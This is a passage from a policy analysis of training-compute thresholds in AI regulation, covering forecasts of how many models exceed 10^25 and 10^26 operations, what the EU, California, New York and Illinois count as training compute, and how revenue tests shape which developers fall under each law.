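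Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the methods. In Kumar and Manning's forecast, models share a fixed total of compute each year, so a larger model leaves less for others. Epoch AI lets the number of models grow by 18% a year and the compute used in the largest training run grow by a factor of 4.6 a year, then checks whether the world could supply enough chips and power. The two studies also used different years to estimate how compute is spread among models.

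The forecasts are not independent, however, since both use the same Epoch AI database. Any gap in its records affects both.

That database includes only models that Epoch AI considers notable. A model qualifies if it improved on the state of the art in a recognized benchmark, has more than 1,000 citations, has historical significance, or has many users (usually a million a month). A model that cost more than $1 million to develop can also qualify. For its forecast, Epoch AI counted only models with a new training run. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 count as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A law that counted every substantially modified version separately would cover more models.

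The gaps are largest for models far below the frontier. In 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 operations, but only 84 of them were notable and had a specific compute estimate. It warns that its projections could be too low by a factor of four or more for thresholds two or three orders of magnitude below the largest run. By 2030, 10^26 may well be that far below the largest run. Still, a run of that size would cost far more than $1 million, so it should qualify as notable on cost alone. Undercounting at 10^26 would therefore come mainly from models that Epoch AI hasn't heard about or whose compute it can't estimate.

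### A threshold that moves with the frontier

Kumar and Manning also consider frontier-relative thresholds, which are set as a fraction of the largest training run so far and therefore rise whenever someone completes a larger run. Their median forecast is that a threshold of one tenth of the largest run would capture 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028.

A small example shows why the number stays steady. Suppose developers release six models every year. Each year's largest model uses five times as much training compute as the previous year's largest, and the other five use 40%, 20%, 5%, 3% and 0.5% as much as the largest that year. The largest model in the first year takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train.

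| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | New models above 10^26 | Running total above 10^26 | A tenth of the largest run (FLOP) | New models above that line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10^26 | 1 | 1 | 2 × 10^25 | 3 |
| 2 | 10^27 | 3 | 4 | 10^26 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 × 10^27 | 5 | 9 | 5 × 10^26 | 3 |
| 4 | 2.5 × 10^28 | 6 | 15 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 3 |

By the fourth year, even the smallest model uses 1.25 × 10^26 operations and exceeds the fixed line. The moving line catches the same three models each year, those with 100%, 40% and 20% of the largest run's compute, because it grows at the same rate as they do. After the fourth year, the fixed line would catch six new models a year unless the industry released more. The industry probably will, which is one reason the forecasts for fixed thresholds keep rising.

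The example assumes that the pattern of model sizes never changes. If more companies could afford to train near the frontier, the moving line would catch more models too. Epoch AI's scenarios use the same cutoff of a tenth of the largest run and range from 3 to 56 models in 2030. The median count grows by 11% a year to reach 11 in 2030, which implies only 6 or 7 models in 2025, less than half of Kumar and Manning's estimate. The count stays fairly steady over time within each forecast, but researchers disagree about how high it is.

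A moving line is also harder to apply than a fixed one. Developers can calculate their own compute, but to know whether they are above a tenth of the largest run, they also need to know how much their competitors used. A regulator could collect the figures confidentially and announce the line, perhaps once a year. It would still have to decide what to do if one company trained a model with far more compute than everyone else, because the line would then rise above all the other companies' models even though those models were no less capable than before.

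### Models counted so far

In mid-2025, Epoch AI published a list of 33 models that it estimated were trained with at least 10^25 operations. To compile it, the researchers examined releases from companies with enough hardware, such as Google, OpenAI and ByteDance, along with benchmark leaderboards and the most downloaded open models. Another 22 models probably fell below 10^25, but the researchers could not rule out that they were above it. The website Tech Jack Solutions reports that a May 2026 update from Epoch AI gives a total of more than 30, which adds little to the 2025 figure.

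For most of the 33 models, the developer has not said how much compute it used. The list marks only Inflection-2's total as coming directly from its developer, though Meta also published one for Llama 3.1 405B. The other totals are estimates of varying quality.

| Quality of the evidence | Models above 10^25 | Of these, estimated above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| High precision | 9 | 1 (Grok 3) |
| Low precision | 14 | 0 |
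| Speculative | 10 | 1 (Claude Opus 4) |

The high-precision estimates are mostly based on a model's parameter count and the amount of training data. One is for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. For many of the low-precision estimates, Epoch AI fitted curves relating compute to benchmark scores for models whose compute it knew, then used the curves to estimate other models' compute from their scores.

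When Epoch AI tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is a serious error for a model near a threshold. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 operations, below the European threshold, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25. It made the same kind of mistake with one of the Llama 3 models, so two of seven tests misclassified a model. By comparison, the Commission allows providers an error of 30% in the figures they report.

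The speculative group includes eight models with no numerical estimate. Epoch AI included OpenAI's o1 and o3 because they probably build on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, and OpenAI had the hardware to train such a model. It included Google's video model Veo 2 because people preferred its output to that of Meta's Movie Gen, which was trained with slightly less than 10^25 operations. These are sensible guesses, but a regulator could hardly act on them without asking the companies.

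Even so, the list is consistent with Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^25. About a third of the 33 models came out in the first half of 2025, a rate of more than 20 a year. To reach the bottom of the forecast's interval, 103 models by the end of 2028, developers would have to release another 70 in three and a half years, or 20 a year. To reach the median of 165, they would have to release about 38 a year, nearly twice the rate of early 2025. That seems plausible given how much cheaper the same amount of compute is becoming. The comparison is approximate because Epoch AI's list may count somewhat more related models separately than the forecast does.

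The forecast for 10^26 is harder to check. Epoch AI projected about 10 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2026. Its mid-2025 list had two, and Grok 4 followed in July, so about seven more would have had to appear in under six months. One of those three, Claude Opus 4, may not have crossed the threshold. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, with a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has since said that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

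The list could also underestimate some models' compute. It puts OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 based on its test scores, but elsewhere on the same page Epoch AI groups GPT-4.5 with Grok 3 as a "next-generation" model by compute. If that is right, GPT-4.5 may have exceeded 10^26.

The largest known run has also grown more slowly than the median scenario assumed. At 4.6-fold annual growth from Grok 3, it would have passed 10^27 operations in about August 2025 and reached 4 × 10^27 by July 2026. But a summary of Epoch AI's research, which links to survey data from July 2026, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, with about 5 × 10^26. Companies may have trained larger models without revealing it. If they haven't, fewer models than expected will have crossed 10^26, because in 2025 and 2026 that count depends mostly on models near the frontier.

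One possible explanation is that companies found better uses for their compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites reports from late 2024 that companies were no longer getting enough in return for larger pre-training runs. GPT-4.5 was widely considered a disappointment when it came out in February 2025. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

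Epoch AI's figure of 10 models by the start of 2026 therefore looks too high. This is only weak evidence about 2030, when models trained with 10^26 operations are expected to be ordinary, but it suggests that the number of models above the thresholds may run a year or two behind the median projection.

### Staff and small developers

Epoch AI concludes that a regulator with a fixed threshold will have to either expand or raise the threshold over time. The median projection implies about 20 new models above 10^26 in 2026 and an average of nearly 80 a year in 2028 and 2029, or one every four or five days. If two people need three months to review a model properly, the regulator would need 10 reviewers in 2026 and almost 40 by the end of the decade. If the threshold were a tenth of the largest training run and 15 models a year crossed it, the regulator would need seven or eight reviewers throughout.

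These numbers matter less if the regulator only has to receive notifications. A few officials could handle 80 notifications a year and choose which models to examine more closely. In the EU, providers may dispute the classification, so the regulator's work grows with the number of models.

A regulator deals with companies as well as models, and there are far fewer companies. The 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list came from 12 developers, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounting for 19 of the models. If these companies release models more often, the number of models could double without any new company coming under the rules. A regulator that already knows a developer's safety practices can probably review its next model faster. Epoch AI names the number of developers as a priority for future forecasts.

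Unless the Commission raises it, the European threshold of 10^25 operations gives small developers more reason to worry than the 10^26 threshold does. If rental prices fell in line with Epoch AI's estimate that chip performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, the cost of 10^26 operations would drop from about $190 million in October 2026 to about $80 million at the end of 2028, still too much for most start-ups. The cost of 10^25 operations would fall from $19 million to about $8 million, which many could raise. The European threshold has already reached beyond the main AI companies, since Epoch AI's list includes a model from Aramco, the Saudi oil company.

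Neither forecast measures risk. If the number of models rose from 10 to 235, the danger would not rise in proportion, because many of the later models would have similar abilities and some would be no better than models that people had used safely for years. But better algorithms, which Epoch AI left out of its projection, would also make the models at a fixed threshold more capable. Even at 1.8-fold a year, the slowest rate of improvement Epoch AI cites, a model trained with 10^26 operations at the start of 2030 would match one that needed about 1.9 × 10^27 five years earlier, which is four times the compute used to train Grok 3.

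The counts also leave out models that companies never announce and models below the threshold, however capable. A regulator could see fewer models than expected above 10^26 and conclude that AI was advancing slowly, when developers had learned to achieve more with less compute.

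## What the laws count as training compute

Suppose a developer trains a language model with 8 × 10^25 operations, then uses another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from rewards for success. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the model exceeds the American threshold only if the second stage counts. Executive Order 14110 left that question open. California, New York and the European Commission have since answered it, but they differ on several other kinds of computation or leave them out.

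### The wording of the laws

The order applied to any model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 operations, as quoted by Data Center Dynamics. It didn't specify which operations to count. Epoch AI describes the order's approach as adding up compute across two stages. That is the natural reading, since reinforcement learning is a form of training, but the developer in the example could have argued that only the main run counted.

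In 2023 it rarely mattered whether a law counted the stages of training that follow pre-training, the main run. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training took 90 to 99% of all training compute when legislators drafted the EU's AI Act. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta's fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 3.5 × 10^23 operations, or 1% of pre-training. But they report that DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on later stages. At that share, a model pre-trained with between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations exceeds the American threshold only if the later stages count.

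California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). New York's amended RAISE Act has almost the same clause, according to the text from the New York State Senate. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, notes that later training could therefore push a model across the threshold even if pre-training did not. Such a model would be a frontier model in both states.

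The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training. One of its recitals extends this to activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

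This broad count applies to the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. For the lower threshold of 10^23, which helps decide whether a model is general-purpose, the Commission counts only computation that directly updates the model's parameters. A developer may therefore have to report two different totals for the same model.

### Reinforcement learning and later updates

During reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts and the developer uses some of them to adjust the model's parameters. By the rule of thumb, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it takes six. If the developer trains on one attempt in six, generation takes 12 operations per parameter for every six used in training. In the example, that would be 2 × 10^25 operations for generation and 10^25 for training. Someone who counted only the parameter updates would get a total of 9 × 10^25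 and conclude that the model was below the threshold.

The state laws count computing "for" reinforcement learning, which seems to include generating the attempts the model learns from, though this isn't explicit in either law. The Commission's general rule also suggests counting them. Erben and colleagues would count any computation that updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on the model's current state. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go program, which learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took 10^11. Leaving out the games would have missed more than 99% of the compute.

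The Commission excludes compute used to train auxiliary models, such as a reward model that scores attempts. It also excludes compute used for evaluations and red-teaming, because these measure a model's abilities without improving them.

A provider has to keep counting after release. The European Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after its large pre-training run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a company releases a model at 9 × 10^24 operations and goes on training it, it must track the total and notify the Commission once it expects to pass 10^25. This is somewhat inconsistent with the recital, which mentions only work done before deployment. The American state laws avoid this problem because they include "any subsequent" training, with no cut-off date.

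Frequent updates can also produce many versions above a threshold. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of major AI companies, recommends that developers report only the best version of each foundation model in a fixed period, such as six months. That would save a lot of paperwork, but regulators might not learn about a weaker version with far more users unless the developer chose to report it.

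### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, meaning text or other material that a model has produced. The Commission counts the computation used to generate such data unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the computation for all 100. Publicly accessible synthetic data are exempt because developers may not be able to tell them apart from other material on the internet.

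Erben and colleagues had recommended not counting the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse. They compared such data to an ordinary dataset and pointed out that an auditor would struggle to tell which samples were synthetic or which model had made them. They acknowledged that the recital lists synthetic data generation, and the Commission followed the recital.

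They also warned against treating companies that generate data differently from companies that buy it. The Commission's rule covers private data from either source, but a buyer may not know how many samples the seller discarded. A developer slightly above the threshold could apparently also lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, even though the model would be just as capable.

Distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher", makes the choice of rule more important. Suppose that a company trains a student with 40 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, all written by a teacher with 400 billion parameters. The teacher's own training took 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The components are:

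- training the student: 6 × (4 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 2.4 × 10^24
- generating the data: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24
- training the teacher: 3.8 × 10^25

The Commission excludes the teacher's training but would count the generation of private data, so the total is 1.04 × 10^25, just above the European threshold. Under Erben and colleagues' recommendation, the total would be 2.4 × 10^24 if other developers could reuse the data. Including the teacher's training would bring the total to 4.8 × 10^25, twenty times the figure under that recommendation.

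According to JD Supra, the first version of New York's RAISE Act had a separate rule that covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million. At Meta's training efficiency and October 2026 rental prices, $5 million buys about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, so the law would have reached some models at less than a thirtieth of the general threshold. The March 2026 amendment removed this rule, so it is now hard to argue that New York's remaining definition covers distilled models by implication. California's definition doesn't mention them either.

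In the Lawfare article *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, Curl (2025) warns that a developer could bypass SB 53 by training a large teacher model and distilling it into a small student model with similar abilities. This gap is probably narrower for a company that trains its own teacher. If the teacher exceeds 10^26 operations, the company is already a frontier developer, although the rules on releasing frontier models would not apply to the student. A company that distills someone else's teacher could avoid the law altogether.

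Curl suggests that California may need to count the teacher model's compute toward the student's total. This would close the gap, but a teacher can have hundreds of students, and even a tiny model for a phone would count as a frontier model if its teacher was one. New York's $5 million minimum would have excluded most such models.

### Failed runs and merged models

The Commission excludes computation if its only benefit is what the developer's staff learn from it, as in exploratory research or a failed experiment with synthetic data. The Frontier Model Forum also leaves out discarded versions of a model, because the final model doesn't directly include what those versions learned. The total is therefore a poor measure of how much a company spent on research.

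The state laws don't mention failed runs. Computation for an abandoned model is hard to describe as part of another model's "original training run", so it probably doesn't count towards the next model. But a company can become a frontier developer by starting a run, because the definition includes anyone who has "initiated the training" of a frontier model and intends to use enough compute. If a company plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations and abandons it halfway, the law may already apply to it.

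Developers can also merge models, for example by averaging their parameters or by using several existing models as the starting point for a mixture of experts. The Commission counts the compute used to train all the parameters that go into the result. The Frontier Model Forum would also count all of it, but only if the developer then trains the parts together. If a chat model and a safety filter just work side by side, the Forum treats them as two models.

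Erben and colleagues consider a developer who combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations, into one mixture of experts. The total is 10^26, but they recommend counting only the largest single figure, 10^25, because combining existing models doesn't necessarily create new abilities. They concede that a developer could use this rule to hide compute. For ordinary merging, they would count any shared starting model once and add the training unique to each version. The Commission's rule seems harder to evade, though it may overstate how capable some merged models are.

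| Computation | Executive Order 14110 | Commission guidelines | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Included | Included | Included |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Open | Included | Included |
| Generating synthetic data | Open | Included unless the data are public | Open |
| Failed or experimental runs | Open | Excluded | Not mentioned, probably excluded |
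| Training the teacher in distillation | Open | Excluded | Not mentioned, probably excluded |
| Training models that are later merged | Open | Included | Open, possibly a "material modification" |

### Two ways to estimate the total

Once a developer knows what to include, it can calculate the total from the model's design or from its use of hardware. The design method multiplies the number of passes through the model by the number of operations in each pass. For large dense language models, this reduces to the rule of thumb based on parameters and tokens. The hardware method works from the chips' running time and the speed they achieve. The Commission applies it to an image model whose training took 200,000 hours on A100 chips. It assumes a peak of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and 50% utilisation:

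200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both count every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. They also exclude recomputation, in which chips repeat some calculations to avoid storing the results in memory. A developer that works from hardware records must therefore use a utilisation figure that excludes recomputation.

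Across 23 pairs of estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. If the design method gives 8 × 10^24 and the hardware method gives 1.4 times as much, only the hardware estimate is above the European threshold. Erben and colleagues recommended that providers report both estimates and use their geometric mean, which here would be about 9.5 × 10^24. A large gap between the two would also alert regulators to possible errors.

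The Commission instead lets providers choose their own method within its 30% margin, as long as they document their assumptions. The Frontier Model Forum would allow approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor techniques that together use less than 20% of the total, unless a regulator asks for it. That seems too generous near a threshold. A model with 8.5 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning would exceed 10^26 only because of the second stage, which is 19% of the total.

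Neither method works well for computation on someone else's machines. A developer that buys synthetic data through another company's online service may not know the size of the model that generated it or the chips the model ran on.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

The European Commission treats a company that fine-tunes another company's model as a provider only if the changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

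The test is relative because a given amount of new training data takes more compute on a larger model. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original training compute is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $24 million at Meta's efficiency and October 2026 prices. SB 1047, by contrast, set a fixed fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, this fallback is almost four times stricter than the normal cutoff. Developers of open models can therefore spare companies that modify their models the stricter cutoff by publishing their training compute.

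A company that meets the test by modifying an ordinary model has to document only its own changes. If the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes the modified model does too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties. When the Commission published the guidelines, it thought few modifications were large enough to meet the test but expected the number to rise.

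The one-third test leaves a gap just below the European threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total exceeds 10^25, but the addition is only 22% of the original. The second company is presumably not a provider, and the first isn't responsible for work that another company did independently. The Commission could still intervene, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

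A small amount of compute can also change a model in important ways. Erben and colleagues calculate that one method of training on preferred answers took about 5 × 10^20 operations for Tülu 405B, which the research institute Ai2 built from Llama. This was roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute used in the original training. The method raised the model's average test score only from 58.2 to 61.2, but they warn that such methods can greatly improve particular abilities.

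### Companies that adapt open models

SB 53's cumulative count is hard to apply to companies that build on other developers' models because the law has no rule like the one-third test. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* interprets the count as covering both the initial training and later fine-tuning. Curl thinks the law seems to require counting both, and gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's open Qwen models extensively. If Airbnb fine-tuned a large enough Qwen model for customer service, it might become a frontier developer.

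Building on a Qwen model would not always bring Airbnb to 10^26 operations. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24, so Airbnb would have to add another 9.2 × 10^25, which would cost about $175 million. The problem arises when the open model is already close to or above 10^26. Curl adds that Alibaba doesn't always disclose its training compute, and when it doesn't, neither Airbnb nor a regulator could be sure of the total.

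Counting only the new work would exempt Airbnb, but Curl points out that it would also let companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, and Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, avoid the law by fine-tuning capable open models. Two companies could also split the work in the example from the start of this section. One could release an open model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, and the other could add 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. Neither company would have used 10^26 operations itself, but the final model would have taken 1.1 × 10^26 to train.

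The statute may distinguish between the model and the company. It defines a frontier model by its total compute, but a frontier developer as someone who has trained or started training such a model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to cross the threshold. On a literal reading, Airbnb could own a frontier model without being a frontier developer, because Alibaba used most of the compute. The model would then have no frontier developer, even though two companies built it. But the definition of a developer refers back to the definition of a model, which includes compute from the original training run, so a court could instead attribute the total to the company that adapted the model. New York's wording has the same ambiguity. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

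Curl proposes counting all the compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. This would cover Google and Microsoft but not Airbnb. Curl acknowledges that this definition is also ambiguous, since officials would have to decide how much AI work is substantial, and large companies in other industries increasingly train models too.

The states could also borrow the Commission's one-third test for companies that modify someone else's model. The table compares three ways of deciding whether such a company becomes a frontier developer. The last column applies the one-third test to models whose total training compute exceeds 10^26 operations.

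| Invented case | Count everything | Count only the new work | Count everything if the new work exceeds a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 added to a model of 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | No | No (under 1%) |
| 3 × 10^25 added to a model of 8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes (37.5%) |
| 2 × 10^25 added to a model of 9 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No (22%) |

The one-third test gives sensible results for a customer-service chatbot and a major retraining, regardless of the company's business. It still misses the last case, though a lower fraction would catch it. It also requires knowing the original model's compute, so the states would need a fallback like the Commission's.

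Curl wants California's Department of Technology to resolve these questions, but under SB 53 the department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. The department took comments until June 1, 2026, and its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. It has to aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. A cumulative count is hard for outsiders to verify when the developer of an open model keeps its training compute secret.

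## 2025 to 2026: California, New York and Illinois enact the 10^26 line

When President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, no American law used the 10^26 threshold. Eight months later California enacted it, and New York and Illinois followed. California's legislators reused the figure from SB 1047, which had taken it from the order, and no state is known to have worked out its own. New York and Illinois then adopted California's definitions almost word for word, though New York's own bill already had a 10^26 threshold.

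### The California working group's advice

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts how California should regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley led the group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

The group sorted thresholds by what they measure: the developer (its headcount or revenue), the resources used to make the model (including training compute), the model's test results, or its impact, such as the number of users. It mainly advised choosing a measure that fits the law's purpose. Revenue may suit a law meant to protect start-ups, while tests for dangerous abilities suit one meant to prevent misuse.

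The choice also depends on whether developers can tell early if a law covers them, whether people can agree on how to measure the quantity, and whether outsiders can check it. On the last point, the group cited an earlier New York AI policy that left companies to decide for themselves whether it applied to them, which led to widespread "null compliance".

The group advised against using compute alone, partly because compute doesn't reflect how people distribute and use a model. Like Heim and Koessler, it thought compute would probably work best as an easy-to-apply first filter. User numbers track risk more closely, but the developer of an open model may not know them. The group pointed to the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission consider several other measures.

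The group was more critical of using company size as the test. It noted that DeepSeek, a small company, had built influential models, and that even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have few employees by some standards. A size test could also catch huge companies in other industries that are only trying out AI. The Institute for Law & AI, commenting on the draft, agreed that a test combining compute with other measures was better than one based on the developer alone. The group received more than 60 submissions. Everyone who discussed compute thresholds acknowledged that they had serious flaws, but some thought the thresholds were necessary and others wanted the group to reject them more firmly.

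### How SB 53 got its scope

SB 53 was Senator Wiener's second attempt at a frontier AI law. Its early July 2025 version covered any developer that had trained, or started training, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of the developer's revenue.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, notes that the bill's 10^26 threshold matches SB 1047's and is ten times the EU's, but does not derive it from evidence about risk. The analysis also misstates the threshold as 10^26 operations per second, a speed that would take about 100 billion H100 chips, whereas the bill referred to total operations. The bill also included a proposed finding that 10^26 "captures the current frontier" and only developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars. This finding came closest to justifying the number,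 but the enacted law omits it.

The committee quoted the working group's warning about compute and responded by adding a second condition, annual revenue above $100 million. Anthropic had recently used that figure in a proposal for transparency rules. Although the group had cautioned against ordinary measures of company size, it did consider revenue suitable for the committee's purpose, which was to avoid burdening start-ups.

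By September the bill was narrower. The committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025), for a September 11 hearing, lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million. Wiener dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and the Attorney General's power to change who was covered.

Under the July version, a company that had trained one model above 10^26 operations also had duties for its other foundation models, though it could leave out harmless ones if it explained why. The final version covers only models that exceed the threshold themselves. A company already covered by the law can therefore release a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations without publishing a risk assessment for it, however capable the model is. This became more important in 2026, when some of the most capable models were below 10^26.

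The September amendments also created a lower tier, so every developer of a model above 10^26 has some duties. Under the $100 million revenue test added in July, a start-up with less revenue would have had none. The amendments therefore helped companies with revenue between $100 million and $500 million but slightly increased the burden on smaller ones.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still objected that the bill should focus on the risk of a model and not the size of its developer. They cited DeepSeek, as the working group had. DeepSeek was a poor example, because DeepSeek-V3 used about a thirtieth of the compute threshold and would have fallen outside the law even without the revenue test.

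### The duties in each tier

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The law concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

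A frontier developer, meaning one with a model above 10^26 operations, has these duties whatever its revenue:

- publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk;
- avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

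A large frontier developer, whose revenue including affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also:

- publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and review it every year;
- summarize its risk assessments in the report on each new model, including how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state regular summaries of risks from using its models internally.

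Employees who assess safety risks have whistleblower protection in both tiers. But the September analysis describes fines of up to $1 million per violation only for large frontier developers. A smaller company that failed to publish its report might therefore face no fine. Neither tier is subject to a ban like SB 1047's on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk.

### New York and Illinois

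New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. The bill originally defined a frontier model as one that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute (MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*). It defined a large developer as a company that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models (Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*).

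Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. In her memorandum, she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test (Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*).

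Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final text, uses the same compute and revenue figures as the California and New York laws. But it defines a frontier developer as someone who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, while the other two also include someone who "has trained" one. Read literally, the Illinois definition might not cover a company that has stopped training such models but still offers an old one. A court may well reject that reading, since the law also regulates deployment.

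The laws differ more in timing and duties:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, but the safety framework only from January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement filed with the state | No | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| Independent audits | No | No | Every year from 2028, for large frontier developers |

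New York's law applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The engrossed Illinois text bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model even partly in the state without a current disclosure statement. A company can therefore come under these laws without an office or data center in either state. A summary by BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, appears to list academic research and Empire AI, a New York research consortium, as exemptions.

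Matching definitions help a company comply with all three laws, because one compute total and one revenue figure determine its status in each state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard. Lawmakers estimate that the three states have about 20% of the country's population but 40% of its AI market, according to Capitol News Illinois.

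Federal pressure gave states another reason to use the same threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order that directs federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws, so that companies don't face "50 discordant State ones". A state that set a different threshold would have strengthened that complaint. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Trump administration strongly opposed any state regulation of AI developers, so matching definitions did not remove the objection.

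### What a revenue test changes

The cost of training a model above 10^26 operations will probably fall, so a compute threshold alone would reach ever smaller companies. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act dealt with this by exempting models that cost less than $100 million to train. But a cost test also exempts rich companies once training becomes cheap. A revenue test keeps small companies out of the heavier tier and still covers large ones.

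The table applies three versions of the rules to invented companies. It uses this October's price of about $190 million for 10^26 operations and assumes that prices fall in proportion to gains in chip performance per dollar, which has improved by 49% a year. The second column includes the $100 million revenue test that the committee added in July.

| Invented company and its only frontier model | SB 53, July 2025 | Original RAISE Act | The three laws as enacted or amended |
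|---|---|---|---|
| 2026: revenue of $20 million, 3 × 10^26 operations costing $570 million | No duties | Full duties | Lighter duties |
| 2026: revenue of $300 million, 1.5 × 10^26 operations costing $285 million | Full duties | Full duties | Lighter duties |
| 2030: revenue of $20 million, 1.2 × 10^26 operations costing $60 million | No duties | No duties | Lighter duties |
| 2030: revenue of $5 billion, 1.2 × 10^26 operations costing $60 million | Full duties | No duties | Heavier duties |

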